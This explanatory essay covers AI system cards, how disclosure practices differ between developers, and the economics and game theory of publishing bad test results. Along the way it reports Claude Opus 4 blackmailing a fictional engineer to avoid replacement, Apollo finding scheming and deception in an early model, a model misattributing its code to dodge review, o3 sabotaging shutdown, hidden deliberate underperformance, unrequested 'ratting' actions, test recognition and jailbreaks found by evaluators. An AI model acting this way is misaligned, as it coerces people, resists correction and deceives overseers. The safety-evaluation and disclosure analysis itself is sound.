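# System cards and the disclosure floor: can AI developers agree on what they must publish?

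## Model cards, system cards and what a disclosure floor means

A model card is a short, structured document that gives one trained AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document that a developer publishes with a release, covering safety tests, the safeguards around the model and the reasons for deploying it. Most frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, now publish one or the other, though some cards have come late or not at all. A few laws require developers to publish, but the companies have not agreed on the contents, so each decides what to include. The format began as a one- or two-page form for much simpler software, which is a good part of why the cards of 2026 differ so much.

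### The 2019 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each trained model they release. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. At the time, a company that wanted to use a face-detection model had no standard way to learn how often it failed, or for which people. The cards were meant for seven kinds of reader: AI practitioners, developers of other models, software engineers, policymakers, organizations deciding whether to adopt a model, technically literate individuals, and people affected by a model's decisions.

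"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a form with nine sections. Model Details gives the builder, date and version. Intended Use includes the uses that are out of scope. Factors lists the groups, instruments and conditions across which performance may vary. The other sections are Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations. Even this first template lets developers give only basic details about training data that is proprietary, and it does not ask them to reveal secret training techniques.

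"Model Cards for Model Reporting" argued most strongly for results broken down by group, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a severe failure on part of the population. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Companies were already using such systems. Older fields had had the same problem. Crash tests had no dummies with typical female characteristics until researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

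Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Similarly, a model can have tolerable error rates for women and for darker-skinned people when each group is measured separately, but a high error rate for darker-skinned women.

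"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two completed cards. One describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other describes the toxicity scorer of Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how abusive a comment is. The scorer's first version did badly on several terms, including "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and its fifth version treated them more evenly. One of the earliest model cards therefore included an unflattering result about a Google product, although it also showed the improved version's results.

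*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) suggested that developers would have a reason to publish cards, because buyers could compare models once the practice became standard. But it warned that a card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that it seemed unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardized enough to prevent misleading ones, intended or not. It called for outside audits and adversarial testing as well. Model cards were also meant to accompany datasheets for datasets, a parallel proposal for documenting how a dataset was assembled and for what use. In 2020 Google turned the idea into software. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) offered a standard template and invited outsiders to say which fields mattered.

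### From the model to the system

The 2019 model card template suited a model built for one task. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, and many questions about it now concern misuse. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardized reporting on such models, the 2019 template includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

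Risk also depends on the instructions a model runs under, the filters on its answers, the tools it can reach and the people who get access to it. Meta made this argument in 2022 under the name "system-level transparency". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's position that risk lies at the boundary of the whole system, from data through model to product, and not in the model alone. Meta has since published 22 system cards, written for ordinary users, on the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as feed ranking and search.

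OpenAI used the name differently. Its system cards for the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023 described the risks it had looked for before release and the measures it had taken against them. This meaning stuck, and by 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues found, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing system cards with safety tests and adversarial testing, while Microsoft put similar material into Transparency Notes and Google kept the name "model card". Usage can vary even within one company. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13, and a few lines later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

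The practice has spread well beyond the companies that started it. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses developers' documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers, including Mistral in France and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China.

### Inside one card of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, shows why the unit of description changed from the model to the system. The two products have the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use and has added classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On tests of hacking skill, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, a difference that would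 not appear in a card describing only the weights.

The card has nine chapters, preceded by a changelog, a summary and seven pages of contents. The three-page introduction covers training data, paid crowd workers and the new safeguards. Chapter 2, at 42 pages, applies Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risk. It covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the danger that a model acts against its operators' intentions. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 does not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The chapter also lists five episodes in which the model fell short of a competent human researcher. In one, it tried to claim that its code came from a human, to avoid a second review.

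Chapter 3 (12 pages) reports on cyberattack skills and on attempts to break the safeguards, including work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Chapter 4 (18 pages) covers harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias. Anthropic admits that the model got worse in some ways in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Chapter 5 (11 pages) is about models that act as agents on a computer, where an attacker can hide instructions in a file or web page.

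The alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends, is by far the longest chapter at 119 pages. Anthropic devotes 36 of those pages to the reliability of the assessment, particularly whether the model can tell it is being tested. The chapter is followed by 34 pages on model welfare (the model's apparent preferences and states), 56 pages of capability benchmarks and an 11-page appendix.

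This card keeps little of the 2019 form. Its sections on training data and usage policy are brief, and it gives little space to results by demographic group, which Mitchell and colleagues cared about most. The nearest equivalent is a standard test of social bias in question answering, which takes up two of the card's 317 pages.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. In the June edition, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that these reports assess the overall risk from all its models together, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, but does not publish a Risk Report with every model.

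### Lengths and headings compared

An online thread of July 2026 gave the lengths of three recent cards as 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The first two figures describe earlier editions but are close to the lengths of the later ones. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive note by the company Bike4Mind, gives 319 pages for Anthropic's original file. Anthropic revised the card on 11 and 25 June, and the revised copy ends on page 317. OpenAI first issued its card with a limited preview of the models, and the 9 July edition of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) runs to 80 pages.

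Anthropic's card is about four times as long as OpenAI's. Most of the difference comes from subjects that OpenAI covers briefly or leaves out.

| Subject | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (pages) | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 317 | 80 |
| Chemical and biological risk | 16 | 11 |
| Cyberattack skills | 12, with tests of safeguards | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 17 | 11 |
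| Alignment | 119 | 17 |
| Model welfare | 34 | no chapter |
| General capability benchmarks | 56 | no chapter |

The two documents are nearly the same length on severe risks. Anthropic's chapters 2 and 3 fill 54 pages. OpenAI's last chapter, Preparedness, named after the company's own risk framework, fills about 48, including some ten on safeguards. OpenAI's other chapters are an introduction, training data, model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and bias, and the bias chapter fits on one page. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the OpenAI card "a light read" by his standards and said it lacks much of what an Anthropic card contains. That is true of the card as a whole, but much less true of its coverage of risks that could cause mass harm.

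Google splits its reporting between model cards and safety reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* covers training material under "Model Data", and the web page for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* has an "Evaluation" section divided into "Approach" and "Results". These headings stay close to the 2019 form. The threat analysis is in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to the safety reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries. The thread's figure of 26 pages probably refers to the safety report, so comparing it with Anthropic's 317 pages sets one part of Google's reporting against nearly everything Anthropic wrote about its release.

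xAI came to the practice late. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, report that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with any extensive card. They collected 22 model and system cards for their comparison and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest was the one for GPT-6 Astra, which Free Systems puts at 28,000 words, still below that average.

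The cards are also getting longer. Anthropic's card of November 2025 was 150 pages long, according to dave.engineer's blog post *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), and the one it published seven months later was 317. Few of the seven kinds of reader Mitchell and colleagues had in mind will get through a card that long, which is partly why Campsie and colleagues built their trading cards.

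Differences in vocabulary make system cards harder to compare than differences in length do. Anthropic uses "AI research and development" for what OpenAI calls "AI Self-Improvement". Anthropic grades biological risk as CB-1 or CB-2, while OpenAI grades it as High or Critical, and each company sets its own definitions. Campsie and colleagues add that two developers may report the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings, and that some report dozens of quantitative tests while others report only a handful. Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and warned that its figures for older models may differ from those in earlier cards.

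### The floor and its three levels

A disclosure floor is the minimum that every frontier developer publishes about each new model, whatever the results. It is a standard of conduct, whereas a reporting template is an agreed list of items that a report must contain, such as the checklists researchers have written for evaluations. A developer could fill in a template for one model and skip the next, but a floor would apply to every model. The floor has three levels, each more demanding than the one before.

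The lowest level is publication, which requires a document to appear at release. Anthropic meets this level by publishing a system card with each major model release, whatever the card contains. The wording still needs care, because the developer decides which releases are "major", and "release" has more than one meaning. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first as a preview to a small group of partners and later to the public, and published a card each time. A developer that published a card only at the public release could still claim to be on time.

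The next level is coverage, which requires the document to report on an agreed list of topics. Cyberattack skill is an obvious candidate, because Anthropic and OpenAI already report dangerous-capability evaluations on it, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. A floor at this level would oblige their competitors to do the same. Model welfare would be much harder to get onto a common list, since OpenAI's card has no chapter on it. The list has to name tests as well as topics, because a developer that never looks for a problem has nothing to report on it.

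The third level is candor, which means the document includes adverse findings, the test results that reflect badly on the developer's own model. The GPT-5.6 card is a clear example. It discloses that in every round of testing so far, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, meaning attacks that defeat the safeguards across many requests. According to the card, the institute had often developed these within hours and expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI could have satisfied most lists of required topics by saying, truthfully, only that the institute had tested its safeguards over several rounds and that OpenAI had worked to fix the specific weaknesses reported.

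A card can also disclose a developer's own unfavorable judgment. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as low, up from very low, citing its greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

An outsider can compare a system card's publication date with the model's release date, and its contents with a list of topics. Candor is harder to check, because the shorter account of the GPT-5.6 safeguard tests would have looked complete to anyone who did not know what the testers had found.

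## Why candor costs a developer, and what an agreed minimum would change

A developer that publishes a bad result in its system card can lose customers and goodwill, while a rival that leaves one out will usually escape notice. The best-known example of such a loss dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card.

### The blackmail test

In one group of tests, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went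 ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the successor as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the successor had different values. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic had built the scenario to produce an extreme response. The model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Anthropic described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

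The card also contained an arguably worse finding. Apollo Research, an outside firm Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model, found that this version schemed and deceived at such high rates that the firm advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It said it had largely fixed that problem before release, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training.

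Three news reports described the blackmail in their headlines: the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* (2025), Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and, for Fortune, Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025). Someone who read only the headlines would not have known that the company and the engineer were fictional, or that the model had just two options. The articles were fairer. The BBC explained the two options and gave Anthropic's view of the risk, and Axios and Nolan told readers that the scenario was fictional.

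*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described a great deal of backlash on social media, and some critics said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Much of the anger was about a different finding, which people called "ratting". In tests where users were committing serious wrongdoing and the instructions told the model to take initiative, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed the press and the police. Goldman thought Anthropic's openness would probably lead other companies to say less about their own models, to avoid the same backlash.

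Those other companies' models behaved in much the same way. On the day of the release, Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "It's not just Claude", as the BBC reported. A month later Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The figure for Opus 4 is higher than the 84% in its card, probably because the set-ups differed. Anthropic again warned that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives.

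The comparison came from a company with an interest in showing that its competitors had the same problem, and a news report of it is weaker evidence than an independent replication. But the rates are close enough to show that the May headlines singled out one developer for a problem common to the industry. The clearest case is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April without a system card on the ground that it was not a frontier model, so the public heard nothing from OpenAI about how it would behave in such a scenario. OpenAI may never have run a test like this one. Outsiders cannot tell a developer that did not run the test from one that ran it and kept quiet, and the May headlines singled out neither.

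The June headline was also different. It was about leading AI models in general and named Anthropic only as the source of the study. This is one headline in one magazine, but it shows how the same finding can do less damage to one company once there are figures for other companies too.

*Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that none of them blackmails anyone in the test. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, however, Anthropic had declined to give full results for an expanded version of the test. The model often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real situation. This is a sound reason for withholding a number, but any developer could give it, and readers of the card cannot check it.

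### How large the penalty is

The accounts of the Opus 4 episode describe reactions but do not count customers lost or gained, so they do not measure the net effect. That effect would be hard to measure because a system card comes out at the same time as its model, and a good launch can raise sales in the same week that the headlines lower them. The episode shows that candor attracts criticism, but not whether the criticism cost Anthropic money.

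A second case, in June 2026, is more ambiguous. Anthropic stated in the card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some requests about advanced AI development, and that users would not see this happening. For cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, the product notifies users when it redirects them to a less powerful model. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do the job or admit that it won't, and that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash had prompted the company to improve its transparency.

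The critics had learned of the restriction from Anthropic's own document, and a rival with the same hidden restriction and a shorter card would have drawn less criticism. But they were objecting to something Anthropic had chosen to do, not to a test result as in the blackmail case, and their objection led the company to be more open with its users. Prompting such changes is a large part of the purpose of disclosure, so it would be wrong to count the whole reaction as a penalty for candor. Some of the anger about "ratting" in 2025 shouldn't be counted that way either, since a customer may reasonably not want software that might report him to the police, however he finds out about it.

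Long cards also give reviewers more to examine. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, faults the company for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. It also concludes that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify it and understates how serious the safety regressions are. Although its title names only Anthropic, the analysis finds similar limitations in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and rates Anthropic as more informative than either on contamination and on comparison with competitors.

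Anthropic's executives believe that candor benefits the company. Before the Opus 4 launch, product lead Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that by sharing its safety standards, the company was putting pressure on all the labs to improve, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Amodei, the company's president, likened its reports of limits and jailbreaks to a carmaker's crash-test studies. A buyer may be shocked to see a dummy fly through a windshield, but may be more willing to buy the car after learning that the carmaker improved it as a result.

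The comparison is a good one, but car buyers can look up crash results for competing models, all obtained by the same procedure, so a carmaker does not look dangerous merely for having tested. In May 2025, readers could look up the blackmail rate of only one AI model. Amodei's argument also depends on buyers hearing about the fix as well as the failure, and the announcement that later Claude models no longer blackmail anyone probably reached fewer people than the original story.

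Some of the attention that disclosure attracts is more favorable. Simon Willison, an independent developer with a widely read weblog, quoted the blackmail passage at length, including the details of the set-up. But Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, argued that the people who need this information are those who, like him, are trying to keep track of the technology, and admitted that they are a minority. A developer may therefore earn trust from a small group of close readers and lose it with a much larger group who see only the headline. The balance probably depends on the customer, since a bank with its own testing team is closer to Lambert's position than someone choosing a chatbot for homework.

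### Why silence does not give a developer away

Economic theory gives a reason to think no floor is necessary. Suppose developers know the quality of their models and can prove it, while buyers see only what developers publish. If every developer is silent, buyers pay each of them for average quality. The best developer then gains by proving that its model is better than average. That lowers the average among the developers still silent, so the next best has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality. Economists call this unraveling, and usually credit it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. By this argument, OpenAI would have published even a poor result for GPT-4.1, because buyers would have assumed something worse if it had not.

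The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a general model of costly disclosure. A firm compares its true value, less the cost of disclosing, with the price buyers would pay for it if it stayed silent. Buyers set that price at the average value of the firms that stay silent.

A simple case shows how this works. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let disclosure cost a fixed amount *c*. If every developer below some quality *x* is silent, the average quality of the silent group is *x*/2. The developer exactly at *x* is indifferent when publishing and silence are worth the same to it:

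*x* − *c* = *x*/2, which gives *x* = 2*c*.

Every developer of quality below 2*c* therefore stays silent. At a cost of 0.2, that is 40% of them. A developer of quality 0.3 would net 0.1 by publishing but gets 0.2 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish. If a shared reporting template halved the cost to 0.1, only the bottom 20% would stay silent. Buyers would then value a silent developer at 0.1, and the developer at 0.3 would net 0.2 by publishing, so it would publish. Lowering the cost of disclosure leaves each developer with more after publishing and also reduces the value buyers place on silent developers.

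How much a template would help depends on what *c* consists of. Bertomeu and colleagues include in disclosure costs both the work of making information credible and the harm that may follow in dealings with regulators, consumers or competitors. The part of the penalty for candor that goes beyond what the finding justifies belongs to the second kind. (If a model really is worse, buyers should pay less for it, and *x* already includes that loss.) A template such as STREAM, a checklist for reporting on dangerous-capability evaluations, saves some of the work. But if paperwork accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.2 and bad press for the rest, halving the paperwork lowers *c* only to 0.175, and 35% of developers still stay silent. To do much better, a template would also have to reduce the bad press, by ensuring that readers see the same test for every company.

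A second obstacle comes from a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985. Buyers may not know whether a firm has any information to disclose, so a firm with bad news can pass for one with no news. Similarly, outsiders may not know whether a developer has run a blackmail test. Suppose that disclosure is free, that quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that half of all developers have not run the test. Dye's model then predicts that 41% of the developers that did run it will withhold the result. If a coverage rule reduced the share of developers that had not run the test to one in ten, the share withholding results would fall to 24%. A rule about which tests to run can therefore increase candor even if it doesn't require developers to publish the results, because a silent developer can less easily pass for one that ran no test.

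Bertomeu and colleagues note that disclosure costs do not always lead firms to stay silent. If a small number of firms could be hiding something disastrous, the average value of the silent firms may be so low that every firm prefers to disclose. Buyers of AI systems might reason this way after a serious accident, but little in the reaction to GPT-4.1 suggests that they do so now.

The other qualification is that publishing bad results hurts some firms more than others, and outsiders cannot see how much, so two developers with equally bad results may behave differently. This helps to explain why any company publishes bad news. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found many negative surprises, which the model with a single fixed disclosure cost would rule out. Anthropic's behavior fits the pattern, if its customers and staff value openness enough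 to offset some of the bad press. The difference between firms also means that a buyer cannot assume the silent developer has the worse model, since its lawyers may just be more cautious.

### What buyers did in an experimental AI market

Unraveling also requires buyers to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people cope in a market where they cannot easily tell good AI systems from bad ones. Each of the 330 participants, recruited online, made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan application, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and each correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

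Some of the systems were "lemons", economists' term for bad products that look like good ones. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, 30%, 60% or 90% of the systems on offer were lemons. Some groups saw only names, and others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for one lemon in three. This made six groups of 50 people. The remaining 30 people faced the market with 90% lemons and saw a second label, for data quality, which together with the first identified the lemons for certain.

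Without labels, participants overestimated the share of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were common. Their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds, even though they found out after each one whether the answer was right. This is a problem for the unraveling argument, which assumes that buyers know what the silent group is worth. Participants judged unlabeled systems too generously in the markets with many lemons, where they should have been most suspicious.

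The imperfect accuracy label did not change how often people used the AI systems, but it changed which ones they chose. It cut the odds of picking a lemon by about 90% in the market with the fewest lemons and by more than half in the other two. With 30% lemons, participants who saw the label earned 36 more coins in each task of ten decisions, a little over one extra correct answer. With 60% lemons they earned 24 more. With 90% lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance, because three out of four systems with a good label were lemons. Full information raised earnings by 91 coins per task in that market. But participants who could identify a reliable system with certainty still handed over only 58% of their decisions, and lost about 147 coins in all by relying on themselves for the rest.

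The experiment's design limits what it shows about system cards. The sellers were simulated, with a fixed price and no choice about what to reveal, so the experiment tested how buyers behave, not whether developers would publish more. The label measured accuracy, which is easier to understand than a tendency to deceive. Participants also got feedback after every decision, whereas a company that buys an AI model may never see the kind of failure that safety tests are designed to find.

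The labels resemble a disclosure floor in one respect, since every system in the market carried a label. The results suggest that a short common minimum can help buyers even when some bad products meet it, provided there are not too many.

The finding about unlabeled systems also changes the publication threshold in the cost model. If buyers infer nothing from silence and value every silent developer at 0.5, the market average, a developer publishes only if its quality is at least 0.5 + *c*.

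| Cost of disclosure | Silent developers, if buyers judge silence correctly | Silent developers, if buyers ignore silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 70% |

When buyers ignore silence, halving the cost of disclosure lowers the silent share only from 70% to 60%, and half the market stays silent even when disclosure is free. Real buyers are presumably somewhere between the two columns. The closer they are to the second, the less a developer loses by keeping quiet and the stronger the case for an agreed rule.

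### A game with two developers

The models so far treat each developer as facing many buyers. A frontier developer also watches a few competitors, and what it gains by publishing depends on what they do. In the following game, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to publish their adverse findings or stay silent. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

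| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | +1, +1 | −6, +3 |
| A stays silent | +3, −6 | 0, 0 |

If both developers stay silent, each gets 0. If both publish, each gains 1, for instance because customers and regulators trust the industry more. A developer that publishes alone gets all the bad publicity and loses 6, while its rival picks up some of its customers and gains 3. Silence is therefore better for A whatever B does, since A gets 3 instead of 1 if B publishes and 0 instead of −6 if B is silent. The same is true for B, so both stay silent, although both would be better off if both published. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each act sensibly and end up worse off.

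Now suppose the two agree to publish, and a developer caught breaking the agreement is sanctioned. A developer that cheats while the other keeps its word gets 3 minus the expected sanction, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction. Keeping its word gives it 1. Cheating is therefore the better choice unless the expected sanction is at least 2. That requires a sanction of 2.5 if outsiders catch 80% of violations, and 20 if they catch 10%. A sanction of 20 is more than three times what a lone discloser loses.

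An expected sanction of 2 is enough to maintain an agreement that both developers already keep, but not to revive one that both are ignoring. If B is silent, A loses 6 by publishing and only 2 by staying silent too, so both may go on breaking the rule. To make publishing the better choice whatever the other developer does, the expected sanction would have to reach 6, which means a sanction of 7.5 if the chance of detection is 80%, or 60 if it is 10%.

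The dilemma depends heavily on the silent rival's gain of 3. Suppose that gain is only 0.5, because few customers switch supplier over a bad headline. Publishing is then the better reply to a rival that publishes, since 1 is more than 0.5, and mutual disclosure holds without any sanction once the two have reached it. But A loses 6 if it publishes alone, so it needs to be confident that B will publish too. If A thinks that B will publish with probability *q*, publishing is worth 7*q* − 6 to A and silence is worth 0.5*q*, so publishing is better only when *q* is more than about 0.92.

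In this version the companies need assurance more than punishment. A promise that takes effect only when every major competitor has signed could provide it, as could reducing the exposure of whoever goes first. If a lone discloser lost 3 instead of 6, A would need to be about 86% sure, and if it lost only 1, about 67%. A shared template could help reduce that exposure by putting each developer's result next to the others', as happened with the blackmail rates in June 2025.

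If Amodei is right that the market rewards openness, the −6 should be positive, and each developer should publish whatever the other does, with no need for an agreement. Her competitors' behavior is some evidence against this. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out. But haste and staff time could also explain a late card, so it doesn't establish the payoffs. Which game the companies are in depends on how much a candid developer loses and how much of that loss its silent rivals gain. The Opus 4 and Fable 5 cases don't measure either.

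Developers release models several times a year, so they can also respond to each other over time. Suppose that each of two developers publishes until it catches the other hiding something, then stops for good. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation lasts if the next release matters to them at least 67% as much as the current one, assuming both can see every violation. The threshold rises to 71% at 80% detection and to 95% at 10% detection. Companies racing for market share may well not be that patient. The threat also serves the public poorly, because when one company hides something, the other stops publishing too.

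### A missing card and a missing finding

The sanction needed to hold the agreement together depends heavily on the chance of detection, so it differs greatly across a floor's three levels. Journalists noticed within weeks that GPT-4.1 had no card, so the chance of detecting a missing card is close to 100%, and a sanction of just over 2 would be enough in the first version of the game. Bad publicity might be a large enough sanction. Much the same is true of a missing topic.

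An omitted finding is harder to detect, although outsiders sometimes catch one. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a public Safety Evaluations Hub with results from its own tests. Within days, as Goldman recounts, the research firm Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged its shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Palisade's work, like Anthropic's tests of its competitors' models, depended on having access to a released model and on thinking of the right test.

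A precisely worded floor can make some omissions obvious. If the agreed list requires only a section on alignment, a developer can write several truthful pages and leave out the blackmail rate. A developer required to report the rate on a named test has to publish the number, leave a blank or make the number up. A blank is as easy to detect as a missing card, and inventing a figure is much more serious than omitting one, because an outsider who repeats the test can expose it. But models may learn to recognize named tests, as Haiku 4.5 did, and then the published number becomes less informative each year.

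Later tests cannot uncover some findings. The Apollo result concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic never released. If Anthropic had left the result out of the card, nobody outside the two companies could have found the same behavior by testing the model that customers received. The chance of detecting such an omission is well below 10% unless an insider speaks up or an outside body has the right to see the records. No sanction that competitors would plausibly agree to is large enough to offset so low a chance of detection.

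## What the voluntary commitments say about publishing

Outsiders can catch a company breaking a promise only if they know exactly what it promised. Between 2023 and 2026, governments announced four sets of voluntary commitments for companies that build the most advanced AI. The first three cover public reports, in increasingly vague terms, and the newest leaves them out.

The Biden administration announced the first set on 21 July 2023. Seven companies had agreed to it, as Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Later that year the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct. The UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that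 others had joined by February 2025. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.)

| | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must companies publish? | A report on safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial testing | A transparency report, with a similar list of contents offered as examples | Capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses; a safety framework; how they carry out the commitments | Nothing |
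| When? | For each significant public release, with no deadline | For each significant release, with no deadline, then kept up to date | The framework by the 2025 summit in France; no date for reports on models | Not applicable |
| For which models? | Generative models more powerful than the industry frontier | "The most advanced AI systems", with no threshold | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Frontier models, with no threshold |
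| With what exceptions? | Dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose | None for the reports, but companies act "as appropriate" | Where openness would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information | Not applicable |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody at first; since 2025 companies can answer an OECD questionnaire about themselves | Nobody; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | An auditor that each company chooses, which reports to the company's board |

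### The reports promised in 2023

The oldest and most specific promise is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, any limitations that affect which uses are appropriate, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing done to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

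The companies commit firmly to publishing the report but less firmly to what it covers, because the list gives only what it "should" include. A company could publish a report that omits bias and argue that it had kept its word.

Under the commitments, the report should give the results of adversarial testing. For everything else, it should give "the safety evaluations conducted", which could mean the scores or just a description of the tests. If it means the scores, Anthropic had promised to report Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate. If it means a description, Anthropic could have written only that it had tested how the model reacts to being replaced.

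The companies also promised that their testing would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination. The list doesn't specify particular tests or include deception of the model's own operators, so a company could keep this promise without ever checking whether its model would blackmail anyone.

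The reporting promise has one exception, for dangerous capabilities, which companies report "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A developer could use it to withhold details of how a model helps with a pathogen. It does not cover results that are just embarrassing or bad for sales, although each company decides for itself what is responsible to disclose.

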